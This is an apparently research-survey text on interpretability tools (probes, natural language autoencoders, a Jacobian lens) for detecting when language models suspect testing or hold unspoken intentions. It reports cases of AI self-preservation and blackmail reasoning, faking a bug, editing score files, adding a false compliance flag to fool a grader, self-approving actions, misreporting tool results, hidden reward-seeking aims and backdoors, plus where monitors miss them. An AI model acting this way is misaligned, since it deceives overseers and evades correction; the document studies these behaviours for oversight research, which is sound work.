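The best layer to probe may also differ between models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, probes separate tests from ordinary use most easily at late layers in small models and at early layers in larger ones, and the signal doesn't strengthen steadily with size. Comparing models at one fixed depth could therefore make a larger model look less aware of being tested than a smaller one.

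### When the words disappear and the behaviour stays

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints more often in contexts that resemble a test than in those that resemble real use. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a function expects, so this quirk is harmless and easy to count.

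The researchers then had the models regenerate selected parts of their reasoning, which removed every mention of a test that a detector could find. The quirk remained. Type hints were 7.0 percentage points more common in the test-like contexts for a Nemotron model, and 65.3 points more common in a smaller replication with Qwen3.5. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found no sign that the models treated the two contexts differently.

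Montoya and colleagues trained linear probes only on examples unrelated to code, then applied them to the coding responses that didn't mention a test. The probes still detected a suspicion of being tested, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. Since the training examples didn't involve code, the probes can't simply have learned what a coding test looks like. But this doesn't show that the models used what the probes detected. The signal was clearer in Nemotron, even though its gap in behaviour was much smaller than Qwen3.5's.

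*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tests more directly whether a model uses its recognition that it is being tested. The researchers took another model trained to behave differently in tests and built one set of probes for recognising a test and another for choosing an action. When they steered the model towards recognition, it behaved more as it did in tests, but it didn't mention being tested proportionally more often. This is causal evidence that a model can act on a recognition it doesn't write down, at least after training that encourages it to. Further experiments combining steering with ablation indicated that writing the recognition down strengthens the change in behaviour.

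The same researchers surveyed open-weight models in scenarios where an AI agent has an opportunity to do harm. Most models almost never mentioned a test. Awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the setting was realistic. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions for the models to reflect on their own thinking. The wording of a test can therefore cause some of the awareness that testers find.

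They also tried nine ways of steering Kimi K2.5, the most test-aware model in the survey. Four came from Anthropic's published reports on Claude models. Only one of those four, the contrast between fiction and reality, worked on Kimi, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its awareness. If a model steered this way behaves worse, we can't tell whether that's because it stopped suspecting a test or because the vector made it more harmful directly. A new steering method could raise or lower awareness and reduced harm in both cases, so awareness and harmfulness don't have to move together.

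A model's output probabilities offer evidence that falls between its text and its activations. After the model finishes a sentence of its reasoning, researchers can add "The user might be testing" and record the probability it gives to each word in turn. If these are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the probability that the model would write all five words at that point is their product, 0.002, or 1 in 500. A tester who sampled 100 responses from that point would not see this wording about four times out of five.

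In some open-weight models, this probability is higher on safety tests than in ordinary chats, even in responses that never mention a test. It takes little computation and is easy to interpret, but it depends on the model having some tendency to state the suspicion. Training that removed this tendency could remove the signal without removing the suspicion.

### Counting suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6

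The largest study of unwritten suspicion in a commercial model uses natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, which turn a single activation into a few sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to Claude Opus 4.6 as follows:

1. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out calls to tools.
2. The NLA described the activation at each token.
3. A separate model, the grader, judged whether each description referred to a test.
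4. They flagged the transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

The grader had to distinguish descriptions that referred to a test from those that only described a task's subject or format. These examples show how it separated the two.

| Test | Counted as awareness | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual honesty | The text belongs to a 2024 "evaluation/benchmark" for language models | The model is weighing several sources with care |
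| SWE-bench, a set of software repairs | "Consistent with swebench task format" | The model is working through code from two named software projects |
| GPQA | The model is thinking about a "GPQA-style question" | The question looks like one from a chemistry exam in India |

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader applied the rule consistently, but the rule counts a description that names a benchmark as suspicion of a test. The description "Consistent with swebench task format" is good evidence that the model recognised the format, but weaker evidence that it believed it was being tested, since a programmer could ask for help with the same repair.

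The researchers ran the procedure on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of them, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Written suspicion exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, the blackmail scenario. For comparison, the procedure flagged two of 50 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Claude for coding. Both were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions had a basis in the conversation even though nobody was testing the model.

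Checking 50 tokens gives a small error rate many chances to produce a false flag. If the chance of a false flag is $p$ at each token and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a transcript is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

With $p$ = 0.001, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, so an error at one token in a thousand would flag about 4.9% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. An error rate of 3% per token would flag about 78% of them. The grader's 97% agreement with people can't rule out a 3% error rate per token, but the low rate on the coding sessions does. Real errors probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower the share flagged.

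The researchers treat the 4% from the coding sessions as a rough noise floor. With only two flags in 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. A result of 6% on one evaluation would mean little by itself, and the pattern across many evaluations is more convincing.

The share of flagged transcripts depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, so it also isn't the probability that the model assigns to being in a test. If descriptions mentioned a test at one token in 200, sampling ten tokens would flag 5% of transcripts, sampling 50 would flag 22%, and sampling 200 would flag 63%, with no change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations or conditions.

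### Do the readings follow the situation?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked in three ways that their measure responds to what the model believes. One was a comparison with real use, which included the coding sessions, randomly chosen conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, and conversations that had triggered warnings for harmful content or for attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. The flagged conversations are the hardest comparison because their subject matter resembles that of a safety test. The measure gave low but nonzero rates on real use.

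In another check, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. The steering vectors came from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the idea raised the share of flagged transcripts and steering away lowered it. This held even on sets of exam questions where the model never mentioned a test.

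The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA could have detected the added vector even if the model had drawn no conclusion from it. The experiment therefore shows that the NLA responds to this direction, but leaves open whether the model's own suspicions produced the original readings.

For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" and ended with four lettered options. In the rewritten version, someone says they have just made a compound in the lab, gives the same measurements and asks which of the four it is. The chemistry is the same, but the person now has an ordinary reason to ask. Claude changed only the users' messages because the system prompts often contained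 technical instructions that the tests needed.

The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise. This check is the most useful of the three because nobody altered the model's activations. But the rewritten GPQA question both removed the exam format and made the user more believable, so a lower reading might mean only that the model no longer recognised GPQA. Researchers could separate these two explanations by keeping the lettered options and adding a convincing reason for asking.

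The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a second measurement that doesn't require a model to write descriptions. In the appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers turned the lens's word lists into a score by averaging the log probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the same average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". If the first average is −6 and the second is −9, the score is 3.

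They compared this score with the NLA's verdicts at about 94,000 positions, each at the start of one of Opus 4.6's turns in an automated safety audit. The NLA had flagged only 198 of them. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement gives the NLA's verdicts some support, because the J-lens is computed from the model's own derivatives and can't produce a made-up explanation. But flagged positions are so rare that the J-lens score would make a poor alarm. If a threshold caught 80% of them and wrongly picked out 20% of the others, it would find 158 of the 198 and raise about 18,800 false alarms.

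The score also passed the three checks. It rose and fell with steering on the same six evaluations, and the realistic rewrites lowered it on all eleven, with statistically significant drops on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher than Claude's coding sessions, and ten scored higher than its ordinary chats.

These words can appear for other reasons, however. Gurnee and colleagues found "fictional" and "disclaimer" near the top of the readouts when Claude began a reply in the role of a demon, a poet or some other character, but not when it replied as itself. They also describe an audit in which a simulated web search gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented news about Anthropic, and the readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Claude had apparently taken the results for an attack hidden in a web page, so it may have suspected only the search results and not the whole situation.

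One sparse autoencoder feature shows how broad such a concept can be. The passages that activated it most looked like ordinary technical prose, such as a discussion of measuring the Hubble constant, but the J-lens associated it with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature also responded to hoaxes, April Fools' science papers and the blackmail scenario. When the researchers suppressed it, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs instead of 28. A concept closer to "this text is made up" was therefore contributing to the model's statements that it was being tested.

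### The blackmail scenario

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the scenario in which the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. The prompt reveals that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The researchers applied the J-lens at several points in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

| What the model had just read | Words in the readout |
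|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (the start of "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The plan to shut the model down | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self", "preservation" |
| A timestamp showing that the shutdown was near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
| The last token before its reply | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

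Gurnee and colleagues interpret this sequence as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, taking the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considering coercion. The lists fit that account, but they don't show whether the model was considering these acts or recognising what the story prompted it to do. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, so words like "murder" in a readout don't predict what the model will do.

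An experimental version of the lens produces short phrases, which give a little more detail. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it produced "blackmail him by revealing" at the sign-off of an email and "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of the email announcing the shutdown. The second phrase makes clear whose deletion is meant, but not what the model intended to do about it.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To test whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers looked at the top 20 words in the readouts on six versions of the prompt and picked those they thought could only refer to the scenario being artificial, including "fake", "fictional", "simulation", "mock", "benchmark" and "testing". They then removed the matching directions from the middle layers at every token and ran each version 30 times.

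| Result in 180 runs | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 | 13 (7%) |

If the ablation had no effect on blackmail and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000. The runs came from only six prompts, so they weren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. In some ablated runs, the model treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most ablated runs, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation, so suspicion of a test was not the main thing keeping Sonnet 4.5 from blackmail.

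The experiment is less informative about unwritten suspicion than its setting suggests, because the model wrote its suspicion down in 71% of ordinary runs, where a person reading the chain of thought would have noticed it. The ablation may also have worked by removing the written statement, which the model could otherwise have reread and relied on. This is more plausible given the finding that writing a recognition down reinforces its effect.

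The fall from 71% to 3% is also weaker evidence than it looks that the model stopped suspecting a test. Removing the J-lens directions for "fake" and "simulation" would make the model use those words less even if it still represented the scenario as artificial in some other form. The blackmail attempts are better evidence, because none of the words on the list refers to blackmail.

Neither the account of this experiment nor the paper's appendix describes a matched control, in which the researchers would remove the same amount of unrelated content and count the blackmail attempts again. They used such controls elsewhere, for example when testing how ablation affects Claude's descriptions of experience. Without one, the 13 attempts could come partly from general damage to the model's reasoning, or from losing a concept like "false" that it uses for more than spotting tests. The changes in the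 model's written reasoning fit the researchers' explanation, but a control with fewer blackmail attempts would support it much more strongly.

The blackmail scenario also exposed a weakness in the NLA measure. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than contained such statements. Sampling explains some of this gap. If 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response express suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only about 28% of the time.

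But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked tokens right next to the written suspicion, and even those descriptions didn't mention a test. The NLA can therefore miss a suspicion while the model is stating it. The suspicion may have been weak in the one layer the NLA reads, or the description may have omitted it for something more useful for rebuilding the activation. A low count on another evaluation could have the same causes, so the measure is better at finding suspicion than at ruling it out.

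### Suspecting a grader

Models are also graded during training, and a model that suspects it is being graded has a reason to write for the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on that model. The model was told not to use macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. NLA descriptions of its activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model did not mention a grader in anything it wrote.

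Anyone who reads the script can see the false line. The NLA adds an explanation of whom the line was for, which is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to use NLAs in later pre-release audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down.

The experiment where Opus 4.6 had to choose a number examined awareness of grading more closely. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The NLA's descriptions indicated that Opus had identified which numbers earned the reward, was still weighing odd against even, and suspected that the task might be an alignment test.

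The J-lens did worse than the NLA on this case. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator the transcript and had it assess claims about what the model represented. The investigator scored 10 out of 10 with the NLA and 4.5 with the J-lens. The J-lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator judged too ambiguous to establish that the model suspected a test. But the correct answers came from the NLA study, so the scoring favoured the NLA. On a blackmail transcript in which Opus never mentioned a test, the two tools did about equally well.

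The edit changed "rewarded" to "penalized" but didn't change the suspicion of a test, so the experiment provides causal evidence only about the reward, and the effect of the suspicion is unknown. The behaviour also depends on the size of the reward and doesn't reappear when researchers run the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface. If the descriptions were right, though, Opus suspected an alignment test and still gave the number that earned the reward instead of the one the user had asked for.

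## Detecting unspoken intentions

Even an accurate readout of a model's beliefs about its situation doesn't show what the model intends to do. A single word in a readout is rarely enough evidence of an intention.

### What an intention requires

A model has an *unspoken intention* if it represents an outcome that it hasn't written down, and that representation guides its choice of action. Suppose an agent deletes a log file that records a failed test. If it intended to hide the failure, then before it issues the delete command, its activations should represent the failure going unnoticed. Changing that representation, for example to one in which a reviewer already has a copy of the log, should make the deletion less likely. If the agent still deletes the file, it may only have been freeing disk space.

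The word "fake" in a readout could belong to such a plan, but it has other possible explanations.

| What "fake" could reflect | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to deceive | The model is about to invent a software bug | The word appears before the act, and removing the concept makes the act rarer |
| A judgement about someone else's text | The model takes some search results for an attack | The word appears while the model reads that text |
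| Recognition of an error already made | The model has just misreported a number | The word appears only at the error or after it |
| The subject of the model's own text | The model is writing about fake smiles | The word appears in honest writing on the same subject |

Anthropic examined how Claude Mythos Preview answered questions about its own circumstances. In one answer, sparse autoencoder features for fake smiles and hidden struggle were active where the model wrote that it didn't want to perform emotions it doesn't feel. The company's system card reports no obvious sign that such features reflect anything beyond the subject of the text.

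A model can also represent an outcome at the right time without acting on it. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. It repeatedly derived 24 and wrote that it would now give 24, but it kept writing 48 and gave 48 as its final answer. An intention that a model doesn't write down can also fail to determine its output.

Researchers often use "intent" loosely. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that its probes detect intent, but by default it trained them on prompts that told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, with the same statement about blue whales in both cases. A probe trained this way may detect that the model is playing a dishonest character, which isn't the same as having a dishonest aim.

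### A corrected number and a false flag

Opus 4.6 reported 491 after its tool returned 492, so the user got the right number but no warning that the tool had failed. The system prompt instructed the model to report results accurately. It also described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, so the user couldn't have noticed the mismatch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions only at the token where the model misreported the result, not at earlier tokens. They conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. Their attribution graph shows that the model's own result influenced the answer more than the tool's did, which could also explain the misreport without deception.

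Results from the Jacobian lens are harder to interpret. In a transcript of the same kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports "hiding" in the readout as the model called the tool, and "secret" just after the wrong result came back. Both words appeared before the answer, which is consistent with a plan, but "hiding" can't reflect a plan to hide the error because the model hadn't seen it yet. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt's description of tool calls as private, which could also explain "secret". Removing the secrecy from the system prompt would test whether the words disappear and whether the model still leaves the tool call out of its answer.

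The line "No_macro_used=True", which Mythos Preview put in a script that used a forbidden macro, looks more intentional. In *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, akulakov points out that nothing else in the script used that variable, so it could only affect whoever or whatever read the code. The post quotes one description of the model's activations as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". That description connects the line the model was writing to an outcome, misleading a checker.

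The flag is at the top of the script, above the code that breaks the rule. If the description is accurate, the model already expected to break the rule when it wrote the flag, or had done so in an earlier draft. Without a readout, a reader could suppose that the model meant to comply at that point and changed course later.

Anthropic's public summary, that NLAs revealed the model thinking about how to avoid detection, is more confident than the evidence allows. A person who noticed the false flag would guess the same motive, and the verbalizer can confabulate, so its description may also be a guess. The description alone also can't show that the thought of a grader led the model to add the flag. Researchers could test this by editing the description so that nobody checks the script, much as they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and seeing whether the flag disappears.

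*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that models that deceive strategically usually write down their intention, and struggle with complex deception when they don't. If so, unspoken intentions are most likely to appear in small acts, such as adding one false line. This may be less true of newer models, which can do more without writing out their reasoning.

### Even numbers for a reward

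Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a much simpler setting, the experiment with odd and even numbers from Nitishinskaya and Schoen, to test whether a hidden thought about grading can guide a choice. The user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, which a formula in the system prompt rewarded.

The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward while the model was still choosing between odd and even. To test whether the reward affected the choice, the researchers edited the description at the closing bracket (">") of the formula's tag in the system prompt, where the model strongly represented the reward. They changed every mention of a reward for even numbers to a penalty. As in the rhyme experiment, they turned the edit into a steering vector, this time averaged over five descriptions, and added it only at that token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

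The model became much more likely to give an odd number, which the user had asked for. A random vector had less effect, and the model always answered with a number. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so the simplest explanation is that the model had been choosing even numbers because of the reward. Of the cases from Anthropic's released models, this comes closest to meeting the full definition of an unspoken intention.

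It is much weaker evidence of a *deceptive* intention. The formula was in the system prompt, where a company using Claude normally puts its instructions, so the model may have treated it as an instruction that outranked the user's request. The model concealed the reason only in the sense of not mentioning it.

The behaviour is also fragile. It depended on the size of the reward, did not reappear through Anthropic's public interface, and changed with small details of the prompt and even with tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model. Because the model was so closely balanced between two answers, a small change could switch its answer, and the same edit might have far less effect on a more stable aim.

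### Invented bugs and edited scores

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, in which the model did things that would plainly mislead someone.

| What the model did | Words in the readout | When they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to find a bug in an operating system's core code, so it inserted one to present as a discovery | "panic", then "fake" | At the comma where it changed course, then on the verb "add" |
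| It edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored | "realistic", "manipulation" | In the sentence where it decided to edit, and as it typed the false values |
| It had a second agent approve its action and used this as a person's approval | "fake" and "fraud", then "unsafe" | As it wrote the message, then as it acted |

The timing evidence is strongest for the invented bug. "Fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written any word suggesting deception, so it can't have been an echo of the model's own text. But the word then stayed in the readout the whole time the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. If "fake" stood for a decision to deceive, it should have faded whenever the model leaned towards honesty, so it more likely stood for an option the model was considering.

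"Realistic" is more informative because it suggests a result the model wanted. Gurnee and colleagues think it probably reflects an intention to make the false scores look plausible. "Manipulation" appeared while the model was typing those scores, so it could equally reflect recognition of what the model was doing as an intention to do it. The words around the self-issued approval are ambiguous in the same way.

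The researchers chose these individual transcripts to illustrate the tool, so the examples don't show how often the same words appear when a model is honest. The researchers also didn't test whether removing the concepts would change the model's behavior.

Researchers tested honesty by putting Claude Haiku 4.5 into 27 long transcripts in which an agent had faked a bug. They then asked the model for a brief progress report. A grader scored each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for explicitly presenting it as real. The average score was 0.25.

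The researchers then interrupted the model during other tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on its replies, which drew on principles Anthropic has written for Claude. When they repeated the test without interruptions, the score fell to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the J-lens readouts before the model began its report.

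Removing 176 related directions raised the score back up to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. So unwritten concepts related to honesty were guiding what the trained model reported. A second test, in which the system prompt gave the model a deceptive role, gave a less clear result. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of directions raised it to 0.23. But the removal also made the original model more deceptive, so some of those directions must already have had an effect before training.

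### An objection that the model doesn't act on

A readout can also show a conflict that has little effect on what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. When the model clearly preferred one outcome, they wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other, then let it continue.

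Immediately after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout. It was much weaker when the researchers chose the option the model preferred, made the model state a wrong capital city, or gave an imaginary person an obviously wrong preference, such as making a cost-of-living campaigner want more expensive food. It was also far weaker in the model before its training as an assistant.

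The model almost never voiced the objection. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had been made to choose, and in 11% it ended its reply. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to write that it had no preferences. By contrast, after a factual error or an imaginary person's wrong preference, it defended the wrong statement just 3% of the time and otherwise corrected itself or stopped.

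"BUT" is therefore good evidence of a conflict but not of an intention to resist. A monitor that treated it as a sign that the model was about to change its answer would nearly always be wrong. The difference may arise because training teaches models to correct false statements but discourages them from insisting on their own preferences. Because the J-lens averages over many contexts, it can pick up an objection that the current context suppresses.

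### A model that learned to cheat on code

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true intentions, so researchers also test their tools on model organisms. MacDiarmid and colleagues made one by training a model on invented documents that described ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. They then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in other ways. After later safety training, it behaved well in chats but not when it worked as a coding agent.

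Gurnee and colleagues compared versions from each stage on 40 ordinary coding prompts. In one, a user asked for a function to check whether a credit-card number is valid, and the researchers began the model's reply with "I". At that word, an ordinary model's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts of the three versions trained on the documents contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" instead. None of the versions showed these words on prompts unrelated to code.

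The researchers call this a representation of deceptive intent, but the words were already common after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded cheating. Reading many accounts of cheating could have linked code with fraud in the model's activations without giving it a plan to cheat. The credit-card prompt also included no test to cheat on, so it is unclear what the model would have been planning. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, which suggests that it has some connection with the behaviour. The signal is therefore a reasonable basis for inspecting a model more closely, but it doesn't identify an intention in any particular reply.

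### A model with a hidden aim

The other model organism has a more specific aim, which is to exploit supposed biases in reward models. A *reward model* scores a language model's responses during training, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, but others weren't, such as giving lower scores to responses that advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

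The five remaining biases help to distinguish an aim from a collection of habits, because a model that wants to please reward models has a reason to act on them and a model with 47 separate habits does not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and they take its behaviour on such generalisation tests as evidence that it has internalised the aim.

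When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model of this kind, "reward" and "bias" appeared at the start of its replies to many kinds of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?" The J-lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the aim, and the logit lens showed neither at the same positions in the model with the aim. A multiplication problem gives the model no bias to exploit, so the words can't be part of a plan for answering it. They were somewhat more common on prompts that did invite a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe.

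### What each tool contributed to an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the hidden-aim model. They varied the agent's tools from run to run. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the behaviours.

| Tool | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Produced odd behaviours, such as chocolate in a recipe |
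| Sparse autoencoder | Found features for individual biases but not for the aim behind them |
| NLA | Connected a behaviour with "known reward model biases", sometimes naming the Oxford study |
| Search of the early training data only | Found the invented study almost at once, so the NLA added nothing |
| Search of all the training data | Did less well alone, because the agent mostly searched the later stages, and improved with the NLA |

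The NLA's main achievement was letting agents find the aim without access to the training data. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. In a typical success, the agent first got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA then supplied a reason for it. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any combination of tools.

The researchers trained the NLA only on general text, with none of the documents about the Oxford study, but they built it from a copy of the hidden-aim model, which had learned about the study. When a description mentioned reward models, the information could therefore have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Either source would lead an auditor to the hidden aim, but only the activation would support the claim that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe. A cleaner test would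 run the same verbalizer on activations from a version of Haiku 3.5 that had never learned about the study and count how often its descriptions still mentioned the study.

The scores also call for some caution, because an agent could succeed by reporting a convincing description from the NLA without any experiment showing that the aim caused the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports, and its instructions explicitly gave credit for evidence from inside the model. Two of the researchers checked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them.

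### Detecting a lie about an aim

Another approach is to ask a model whether it has a hidden aim and check whether its denial is a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to recognise *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model believes to be false. They deliberately did not try to detect deceptive intent. In nearly all their training examples, the text alone shows that the statement is false, for instance because it contradicts an earlier tool result.

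They then tested the probes on transcripts whose text didn't reveal whether the model was lying. Two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With their written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The best probe caught 94% of the lying denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. Earlier probes had failed in this setting, so this is a considerable advance. The result shows that a lie can be detected from the model's activations even when the text doesn't reveal it, although it doesn't show that the goal guides anything else the model does.

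The same probes were slightly better at catching sabotage than monitors that read only an agent's actions. On 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, they scored an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best of those monitors. But the researchers had instructed the agents to carry out a secret side task. After each step, they asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations as the agent answered. They counted a detection as correct only from the first harmful step onwards. Detection at that point could help someone stop an agent early, but the test measures recognition of an action already under way, not detection of a plan to take it.

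A probe can look for a plan before the model writes anything. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tests a probe that reads a model's activation at the last token of the prompt. In 96% of cases, the probe detected a version of Mistral 7B that deceived knowingly. Another version believed its own justifications, and its activations in the middle layers looked much like those of an honest model. A probe for deception can therefore miss a harmful aim that the model doesn't represent as deceptive.

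### Aims that nobody planted

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* defends the hidden-aim model as a realistic test. Models do learn to exploit errors in reward models, and this one doesn't reveal its aim when auditors can only talk to it. It is therefore a better test than a model simply told to lie.

The model's aim may still be unusually easy to read. The invented study gave the model a name for what it was doing, and the NLA could repeat that name. Ordinary training might instead produce a vague tendency to prefer whatever looks finished to a grader, with no document describing it. No single word would capture that tendency, and a verbalizer might never have learned a phrase for it. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read. The aim appeared even during multiplication, which gives an auditor many more chances to detect it than if the model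 represented it only when it could act on it.

Training could also produce the harmful behaviour without an intention. If training rewarded false compliance flags often enough, a model might learn to add them automatically, without representing a grader. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised behaviour of this kind might bypass the J-space. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a hypothetical extreme case, a model that only looks up responses in an enormous table. Some of those responses could mislead people even though the model would have no plan for a readout to find.

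## What it means when a readout finds nothing

A model that misleads people out of habit can produce the same unremarkable readouts as an honest one. Most readouts in an audit will show nothing alarming, and the auditor has to decide how much that proves.

Suppose the agent that deletes a log file recording a failed test has readouts containing only words such as "disk" and "cleanup". To conclude that it wasn't trying to hide the failure, the auditor has to make four assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that the model would represent such an aim, that the tool could express it, that somebody read the right layer and token, and that training hasn't changed how readings relate to behaviour.

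### Content that a tool can't express

If the agent deleted failed logs so often in training that doing so became routine, its aim may never enter the J-space, just as Claude's character count didn't when Claude wrapped lines. Partly for this reason, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

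A model can also hold information in a form it can't report. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, which found that models store a person's name and traits in one form while the text is discussing that person and in another after the text has moved on. When asked directly, a model can access only the first form. A tool that reads only reportable content could therefore miss a reviewer mentioned a page earlier, even if the model is still using information about that reviewer.

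Backdoors raise the same problem in a more serious form. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that a particular phrase, the trigger, sets it off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to put its own trigger into words even though other techniques can detect it. They are unsure whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) would find such a trigger. They call the concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits so far.

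*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines a backdoor that some tools would miss. The developers of the 32-layer model Gaperon planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words, which makes the model switch to French 98.9% of the time when it follows English text. The researchers fitted a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of ordinary sentences. The probes detected French at every layer on natural French text. On English text followed by the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to 1 only at the very end. Anyone relying on a probe at layer 20 would have expected the model to continue in English.

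To find out where the signal was, the researchers first ran the model on a text with the trigger. They ran it again with random noise in place of the trigger's starting vectors, which brought the English back. They then copied one component at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}}$$

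Here $D$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. If $D$ is 5 with the trigger, −3 with noise and 2 after copying one component, that component recovers 5/8, or about 62%, of the effect. The feed-forward step of the last layer recovered about that much by itself.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger's tokens into the last position of the text. Corrupting that position at any later layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have passed through the layers where the probes detected only English. However, this test does not isolate the trigger's signal, because the last position also carries everything else the model needs to predict its next word, and corrupting it damaged the model's other abilities.

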